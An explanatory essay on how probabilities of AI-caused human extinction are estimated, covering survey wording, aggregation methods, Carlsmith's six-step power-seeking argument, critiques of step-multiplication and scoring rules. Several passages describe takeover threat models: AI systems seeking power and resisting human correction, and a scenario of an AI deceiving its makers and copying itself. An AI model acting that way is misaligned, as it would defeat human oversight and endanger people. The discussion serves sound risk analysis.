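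Comparing answers from the same people shows more clearly how much the question matters. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction by then, a ratio of about 5.6. For 2030, the figures were 0.01% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 100. Because the ratio varies, a reader who knows only one of the figures cannot work out the other.

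Definitions probably also explain part of the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters, since large numbers of people could survive an AI takeover. But a gap between 25% and 2.13% is hard to explain by definitions alone. The tournament had more forecasters and paid them for good forecasts. Samotsvety's members may have spent longer on the question and known more about the technology, though this is a guess. One member warned readers not to overestimate the precision of the figures.

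The AI researchers' question has a different problem, because it combines extinction with disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates what they said.

AI Impacts also gave randomly chosen researchers slightly different versions of the question:

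| Version (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first row, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

People who saw the question about losing control of AI, in the middle row, gave higher answers than people who saw the general question. That row should have the lowest numbers of any version without a deadline, because every catastrophe that comes from losing control of AI also comes from AI, while the general question also covers catastrophes such as wars with AI weapons. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the much smaller 2022 survey had the same pattern. The group's answers are incoherent when taken together, although no individual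 researcher was incoherent, because each saw only one version. The most likely reason for the higher answers is that the narrower question describes a way for the catastrophe to happen, and a danger seems more probable to people who can picture it.

The definition of powerful AI has an even larger effect, and it influences any estimate that depends on when such AI arrives. In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply was 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why two such similar milestones are about 70 years apart. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI, under one definition, would exist by 2060. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to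 cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the economy as deeply, would exist by 2070.

### How a deadline changes the answer

In the Longitudinal Panel's ninth wave, the median expert gave AI a 1% chance of killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid. If progress is slow, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk from rapid progress, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

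AI researchers, by contrast, gave similar probabilities with and without a deadline. Adding "within the next 100 years" left their median at 5%, and the small drop in the mean could be due to chance. They may expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century, which would fit their forecast that machines will outperform people by 2047. Another possible explanation is that each researcher saw only one version of the question. Forecasters in the tournament gave probabilities for several dates, so they had to think about what the extra years would add. Someone who sees a single date may give a general sense of how dangerous AI is and pay little attention to the date.

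Answers also depend on whether the question asks for a probability or a year. AI Impacts gave half of the researchers specific years and asked how likely each milestone was by then, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for the years. People who named years put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, while the answers of people who named probabilities implied 34 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. A reader can try both in a few minutes, and very different answers would show that their estimate of the date is not firm.

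### Percentages and "one in X"

The largest effect of wording by far comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which for AI means a fall from 1 in 50 to something like one in tens of millions.

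The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it cannot show which change caused the difference in answers. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed. One thought changing the form would be enough, because people see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another expected the examples to matter more, and suggested testing this by giving some people percentages alongside examples of very rare events, and others odds alongside common ones, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

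Critics of the AI researcher survey have asked whether its "5%" could stand for a tiny probability. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because someone who believed the probability was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, which are even less likely to stand for one. And people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher answers, although they had presumably come across other rare dangers while doing so.

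The last of these arguments is the best one. The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it seems, because it would apply equally to the college graduates. They too gave 5% for extinction from all causes rather than 0% or 1%, yet the other format produced answers around a million times lower. Many of them probably had no settled probability and were guided by the scale they were shown, in which case neither answer is their true estimate.

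How far this applies to experts remains unknown. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants were less open to the effect because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but if the original effect is a millionfold reduction, an effect one-thousandth as large would still cut an estimate a thousandfold. People can test their own figure by stating it both as a percentage and as "1 in" some number, and if they are comfortable with "0.5%" but not with "1 in 200", they have not yet settled on an estimate.

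### Who replies

The people who answer are never a random sample of those who could have. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience a version of the general question that AI researchers had answered. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come, but also mentions a change in the wording, the use of ranges such as 40% to 60% as answers, and more than two years of further AI progress.

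Interviews are open to the same bias. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, covers twelve video interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the videos, found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but not of how many are.

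AI Impacts tried to avoid such a sample. It wrote to every author it could reach, paid respondents, and said in the 2023 invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Still, only 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Worried researchers could have been more likely to reply, so AI Impacts looked separately at those who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. This is strong evidence that committed worriers do not produce the median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which a few answers of 80% or 90% can raise considerably without changing the median. Portfolio also reports that the survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

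Someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity's control of its future and still worry more, day to day, about false information. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question.

In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the difference between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may therefore come from how the organisers found their experts rather than from expertise itself. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high probabilities for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so a person's estimate for AI seems to depend partly on how dangerous they think the world is in general.

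The language models agree with each other far more than people do. The middle 90% of them gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the AI researchers gave between 0% and 70%. But the 241 models are not independent judges, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. They learn from much the same text, which includes news about expert surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, researchers, polls or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, but newer models did not. The study is best read as a measure of what chatbots tell users, and adding the models to a table of expert opinion would count some of the experts twice.

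### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers designed it partly to find out whether discussion would bring estimates closer together. Participants forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast well. It could not wait until 2100 to check the answers, so for distant questions it rewarded people who accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

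*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. They disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

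Several participants later blamed the format for the failure to agree. They exchanged written comments with about a dozen people, most of them under anonymous usernames. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime, and another would have preferred calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If these accounts are typical, many participants never really argued with each other, so their failure to agree is weak evidence about whether argument can change minds. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds, which is harder to blame on slow replies. The institute's 2023 project with 22 people provides further evidence.

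The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its probabilities are now four years old. The superforecasters' figures were low largely because they expected powerful AI to come late or not at all. When they assumed it would arrive by 2070, they raised their probability of extinction caused by AI from 0.38% to above 1.5%. Their later record on short-run questions about AI is therefore relevant to how far the 0.38% can be trusted.

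### A share of votes is not a probability

Even a careful organisation can misreport its own question. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked members of the Longitudinal Panel what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each one as the closest match to reality. It then reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

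Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. They expect 80% of the panel to report rapid progress if it happens, and 15% to report it even if it doesn't, because people will read the evidence differently. Their expected share is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%, so they would answer "about 22%", more than double their probability of rapid progress. Someone almost certain that progress will be moderate could give the same answer if they expected a divided panel.

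Readers of the report noticed that the institute had not mentioned that respondents were judging which scenario would be the *closest* match, and had treated a predicted share of votes as a probability. The institute's corrected text says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction matters for the 2026 risk figures because combining the median expert's 2% and 10% into one probability requires knowing how likely slow and rapid progress are, as well as a figure for moderate progress. The 23% and 28% can't serve as weights because they are not probabilities. Without the missing figures, the most accurate summary of the experts' view is the two separate conditional forecasts.

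### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The mean is 21%, and the 80% answer accounts for about three quarters of it. The median, the middle answer, is 5%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds, which Ana and Ben used in the earlier example. The five probabilities correspond to odds of 1:999, 1:99, 1:19, 1:4 and 4:1. Multiplying the five ratios together and taking the fifth root gives about 0.056, or odds of 1:18, which is a probability of about 5%. The agreement with the median is a coincidence of these numbers, as small changes to them reveal:

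| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 80% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 80% becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 21.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 21.2% | 5% | 0% |

Differences between small probabilities barely affect the mean, so a sceptic who says one in a million counts almost the same as one who says one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds reflects those differences, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever everyone else says. The median is hard for any one person to move, but it doesn't show how far apart the other answers are.

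Whether to use the mean or the geometric mean of odds depends on why the five people disagree. If exactly one of them has the right view of the world, and each is equally likely to be that person, the mean is correct because it weights each probability by the chance that it is the right one. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five are looking at the same risk and their errors are about as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low.

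The geometric mean of odds also fits better with Bayes' rule. If all five people learn something that triples their odds, the geometric mean triples too, and the pooled probability rises from 5.3% to 14.3%. The mean of their new probabilities is 30%, but tripling the odds of the old mean, 21%, gives 45%. So with the mean of the probabilities, the result depends on whether the group pools its views before or after it hears the news.

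These choices affect how real surveys are reported. From the same 1,321 answers, a journalist could report that AI researchers see a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, using the median, or a 1 in 6 chance, using the mean. Neither figure measures how much the researchers disagree. In the December 2024 round, the quartiles were 1%, 10% and 25%, so the odds at the upper quartile were 33 times those at the lower one. The commentator Richard Hanania infers from these quartiles that the field "can't agree on anything". That is too strong, because at least three quarters of the researchers gave 1% or more.

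The spread was wider in the tournament. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pools these forecasts using the geometric mean of odds and gets an annual risk of about 0.0055%, or roughly 0.4% by 2100. This method also has to exclude the seven most optimistic people, because even one zero would make the pooled risk zero. The median can include them, because a zero counts as just another low answer.

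## Can the probability be built up from smaller judgements?

Most surveys ask for one number, and the person who gives it may not know where it came from. The alternative is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

This rule of probability holds for any event, however someone divides it into steps. People disagree about which numbers to put into it and whether a catastrophe has to pass through the listed steps.

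### Six steps to catastrophe by 2070

The most widely discussed attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system with faulty goals might seek more power and resist people who tried to stop it.

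| Step | Claim (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
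| Major failure | Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. On difficulty, Carlsmith expected that nobody would have full control over an AI's goals, but thought that training hard against power-seeking might help a lot and that ordinary testing would expose many problems. On disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of ending human control, and that the world might respond more competently after damage on that scale.

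He called the result a lower bound, because AI could also take power in ways that skip one of his steps, and said he would add a percentage point or two for those. His estimate did not include people misusing AI. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new figures for the steps. Raising disempowerment to 80% could have been enough, since that alone gives 10.3%. Readers can also substitute their own numbers. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has made feasibility certain, and changes nothing else, gets 7.9%.

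### Where the reviewers parted from him

Twelve reviewers answered the same questions, and their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters did so too, under a $231,000 contract between Open Philanthropy and the forecasting company Good Judgment. Here are their combined answers and those of four of the twelve:

| | Feasibility | Incentives | Difficulty | Major failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
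|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more impressed by the technology than Carlsmith was, even though their overall figure is a fifth of his. Their first three figures multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, so they thought it more likely that people would be tempted to use dangerous systems that are hard to make safe. Their last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%, because they expected people to contain the failures and doubted that a permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe. Some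 of the twelve shared that doubt. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the last step 50%, partly because the AI systems' values might turn out better than human ones.

The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, not 1%. This can happen when an organiser combines the answers to each step separately, because the typical answer to one step may come from different people than the typical answer to the next. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall, so his total can't be just the product of his steps.

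Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a better argument that AI agents would seek power at all. His answers on difficulty and disempowerment alone make his product 32,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Garfinkel expected APS systems to arrive later and thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expected them around 2030 and doubted there would be early disasters bad enough to make people act.

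Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to defer to them on such distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does.

### How small changes add up

Ten percentage points is well within the range of what a careful person might say on a different day, and here is what it does to the total:

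| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Incentives up from 80% to 90% | 5.8% |
| Difficulty up from 40% to 50% | 6.4% |
| First five steps all up by 10 points | 12.0% |
| First five steps all down by 10 points | 1.8% |

The total is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a ten-point change affects it more when the probability is low. Raising a step from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth. If someone's errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. But people who are generally optimistic or pessimistic about AI will probably err in the same direction at every step, and then the errors compound.

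### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, advises against the whole method. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his case with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

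The original 2% may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already won four stages would still have only even odds at each remaining one. An invented example shows how much earlier steps can change the odds of later ones. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. On its own, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step's chance rises to 82%. If the second also happens, the third's chance rises to 89%. The correct product is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%.

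People who know that they should condition on the earlier steps can still fail to do it fully, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chances of five ways to avoid catastrophe, and said that each estimate assumed the earlier ones had failed: a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe, a 70% chance that better methods do, a 60% chance that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that AI cannot defeat humanity. This leaves a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying the estimates are conditional does not make them so. The second 70% is hard to defend, because the failure of ordinary training would be evidence that the problem is hard,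 which should lower the chance that better methods succeed.

The same reply lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, such as a single rogue system among many safe ones, or a slow loss of human influence without any takeover. Such omissions make the total too low even when every listed figure is right. The blogger separately gave misuse by people 8%, so his 2.6% was not his estimate of all the danger from AI.

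The third charge is that people tend to give middling probabilities. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, points out that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence against the charge, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

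Soares's own figures are a better test. He got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so adding steps lowered his answer, but by far less than the gap between 77% and 5%. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about AI. In the three-step version, Soares gave a 95% chance that misaligned systems in use would cause a catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 20%. Soares thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so the world would probably get no warning. If there was a warning, he expected the world to waste it, as he thought it had with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the much stronger reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

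Soares also argued that survival can depend on many things going right. Suppose it requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three. This is a good reply, and the same objection applies to multiplying the steps to catastrophe, since either list can omit other routes to the outcome.

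### Stories that sound too likely

The opposite worry is that people believe detailed stories too easily. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about a woman, Linda, who sounded like a feminist. Many judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* attributes the mistake to how easy it is to picture Linda as a feminist, and adds that people with statistical training made it about as often as others. The AI researchers' answers fit the same pattern, because they were higher for the narrower question about losing control of AI than for the broader one.

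Each detail added to a story in which an AI deceives its makers, copies itself, makes money and builds a weapon can only make the story less likely, but it can make the story seem more likely. Splitting the story into steps helps correct this error. It also helps show how much has to happen for the story to come true, which a short argument can obscure. Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own argument. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong.

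Listing routes can go wrong in the same way as listing steps. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many separate routes to an outcome, then adding them up, gives far too high a total. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1% chance and a worried person gives each 3%, the total is 30% instead of 10%. The post adds that people rarely do this sum openly, and instead say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to add them up.

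In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended the method against Yudkowsky, who had called Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, saw no other serious route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be high. He granted that it is hard to imagine earlier steps as if they had really happened. But he pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of steps to predict how many people who see an offer will buy, and that this works better than guessing the final rate directly. That supports the method where people have data for each step and soon learn the result, but most of Carlsmith's steps have no such data.

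In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith argued that the right number of steps depends on the claim. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you requires several unrelated events, so a forecast should multiply their probabilities. If a common cause links the steps, the forecast should include that cause as a separate step. This seems the best answer to both worries, though it leaves a lot to judgement. Forecasters can check their work by estimating the total directly before multiplying. If the direct estimate is 20% and the product is 5%, then either routes outside the list add 15 percentage points, or some of the steps are too low, or the direct estimate is too high, and the forecaster should be able to say which.

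### The engineering version

Nuclear engineers have multiplied steps since the 1970s, when a US study of reactor safety split accidents into component failures and estimated each. In 2025, researchers adapted the approach to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, choose a type of attack, break it into measurable factors, estimate each factor without AI as a baseline, pick indicators such as AI test scores, ask experts how far AI at a given score would change each factor, and combine the answers. For cyberattacks the calculation is:

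yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million in damage. The total damage is $40 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 60 groups, 5 attempts each, a 15% success rate and $2.5 million per success, the total nearly triples to $112.5 million, even though no factor rises by more than half.

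The expert estimates follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. The experts then compare answers and discuss why they differ, mainly to find out whether they understood the question in the same way and have seen the same evidence. Each gives a second estimate in private, so nobody has to agree with the group, and the organisers combine these estimates mathematically. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies them together, which produces a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure.

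*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. They also disagreed more as the AI test tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable systems. They differed widely in how sure they were of their own ranges.

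Language models role-playing as experts supplied estimates at a larger scale. Their probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, and they expressed more certainty. In seven of the nine risk models, the estimated damage was higher with the AI available at the time than in the baseline. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, but hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

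### What the modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, describes two problems that Yudkowsky and Soares had already raised. Most current models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the links properly takes a lot of work, because five factors have 10 pairs that might be linked, and ten factors have 45. The models also cover only some of the ways an attack could happen, so many of their results are probably lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to improve first, but it can't show that a system is safe.

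More detail does not necessarily help, because every added step needs another estimate. When the evidence is poor, a detailed model can look accurate even though its answer depends on guesses. Most models also describe a single moment, although defenders and attackers keep reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement that researchers should build several different models and compare them. Even if two models give different estimates of the yearly damage, the same precaution may reduce it most in both.

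The hardest problem is validating these models. Modellers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that these models describe have not happened. The workshop's best suggestion was to test parts of a model separately. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give novice hackers access to an AI and measure how much more they can do with it. A modeller can then compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step.

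Cyberattacks suit this approach because they are frequent, their damage can be measured, and security researchers have catalogued the steps attackers take. If a model implies that damage will rise tenfold and next year's losses barely change, its builders know something is wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI as well, but Jackson and colleagues note that it has no comparable catalogue and no past cases from which to build one. Human extinction also has no baseline rate and can happen only once, and an AI that resists correction could switch to another route whenever people block a step. Some critics conclude that no valid model of extinction is possible.

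Some steps in Carlsmith's argument are closer to engineering risk estimates than others. A trillion dollars of damage is a bounded harm, and smaller failures before it would leave records that modellers could use. They have far less evidence about disempowerment, and that step accounts for the largest part of the gap between Carlsmith's overall probability and the superforecasters'. His estimate for it is 40%, eight times their 5%.

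## How can forecasts be judged before anyone knows the outcome?

It may take decades to learn whether Carlsmith or the superforecasters were closer to the truth about disempowerment. Forecasters who never expect to be scored have little reason to work hard on their answers, so researchers have looked for substitutes they can score now.

### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

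Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can also settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Agreement on any of these is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the careful work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, 500 million is the only stable answer.

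The method therefore assumes that the other team contains diligent people and that forecasters expect it to be unbiased. The second assumption is harder to meet for AI risk. In the model Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and do best by reporting a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from the other team. Suppose Mia thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction but expects the other team's median to be 0.4%. If she cares equally about truth and prize, she will report 5.2%, and if she cares only about the prize, 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters don't benefit from assuming that people with excellent records are biased. That is reasonable for elections, but Mia may know quite well what superforecasters think about AI.

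Karger and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In one, in June 2021, 1,284 online participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, such as how many new COVID-19 cases India would report. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that could win prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The median scores for best guesses, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. A second measure, which used the whole range each person gave, put the accuracy group slightly ahead of the matching group. So on short-run questions with plenty of public data, people forecast about as well when rewarded for matching a good panel as when rewarded for accuracy.

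The second study shows that the method can miss large errors that forecasters share. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 different policies. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and just under 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Members of the two teams could still have scored very well when judged against each other, because the rule never compares a forecast with the actual number of deaths.

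Larger teams would not have fixed this, because adding people does not remove an assumption they all share. Larger teams are more likely to find obscure information. For example, if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. In a survey after the study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

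### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Reciprocal scoring penalises people with unusual views, even when they are right. The Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, can reward them. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. The mark for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

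Suppose respondents are asked whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. They all predict that 20% of respondents will say yes, but 30% do. Each "yes" then scores ln(30%/20%) ≈ 0.41, and each "no" scores ln(70%/80%) ≈ −0.13. When predictions differ, the rule uses their geometric mean. Respondents also get a separate score for how accurate their predictions are, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

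The rule works because people's own opinions tell them something about how common those opinions are. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 40% or 10% of respondents see a high risk. Someone who sees a high risk can treat their own view as a sample of one, which makes the 40% case four times as likely as the 10% case. They then expect 34% to say yes, while someone who sees a low risk expects 22%. People on each side therefore think that the others underestimate how common their view is, so they expect their honest answer to turn out surprisingly common. If everyone else is honest, the expected marks are:

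| Real view | Share of "yes" the person expects | Expected mark for "yes" | Expected mark for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 34% | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Low risk | 22% | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Prelec's proof assumes that there are many respondents, and that they start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion is and revise them by Bayes' rule. People who worry about AI and people who don't often move in different circles, so they may not share those starting beliefs. But the Bayesian truth serum can work even when people don't meet the assumptions exactly. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which it made answers to online surveys more honest.

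But it can reward only honesty. If many respondents have read the same faulty calculation, and more of them believe it than anyone predicted, those who believe it will score well despite being wrong. Reciprocal scoring has the same problem. Agreement among informed people is good evidence when they make different mistakes, but forecasters who read the same articles and learned the same methods may well make the same ones.

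### Betting on the end of the world

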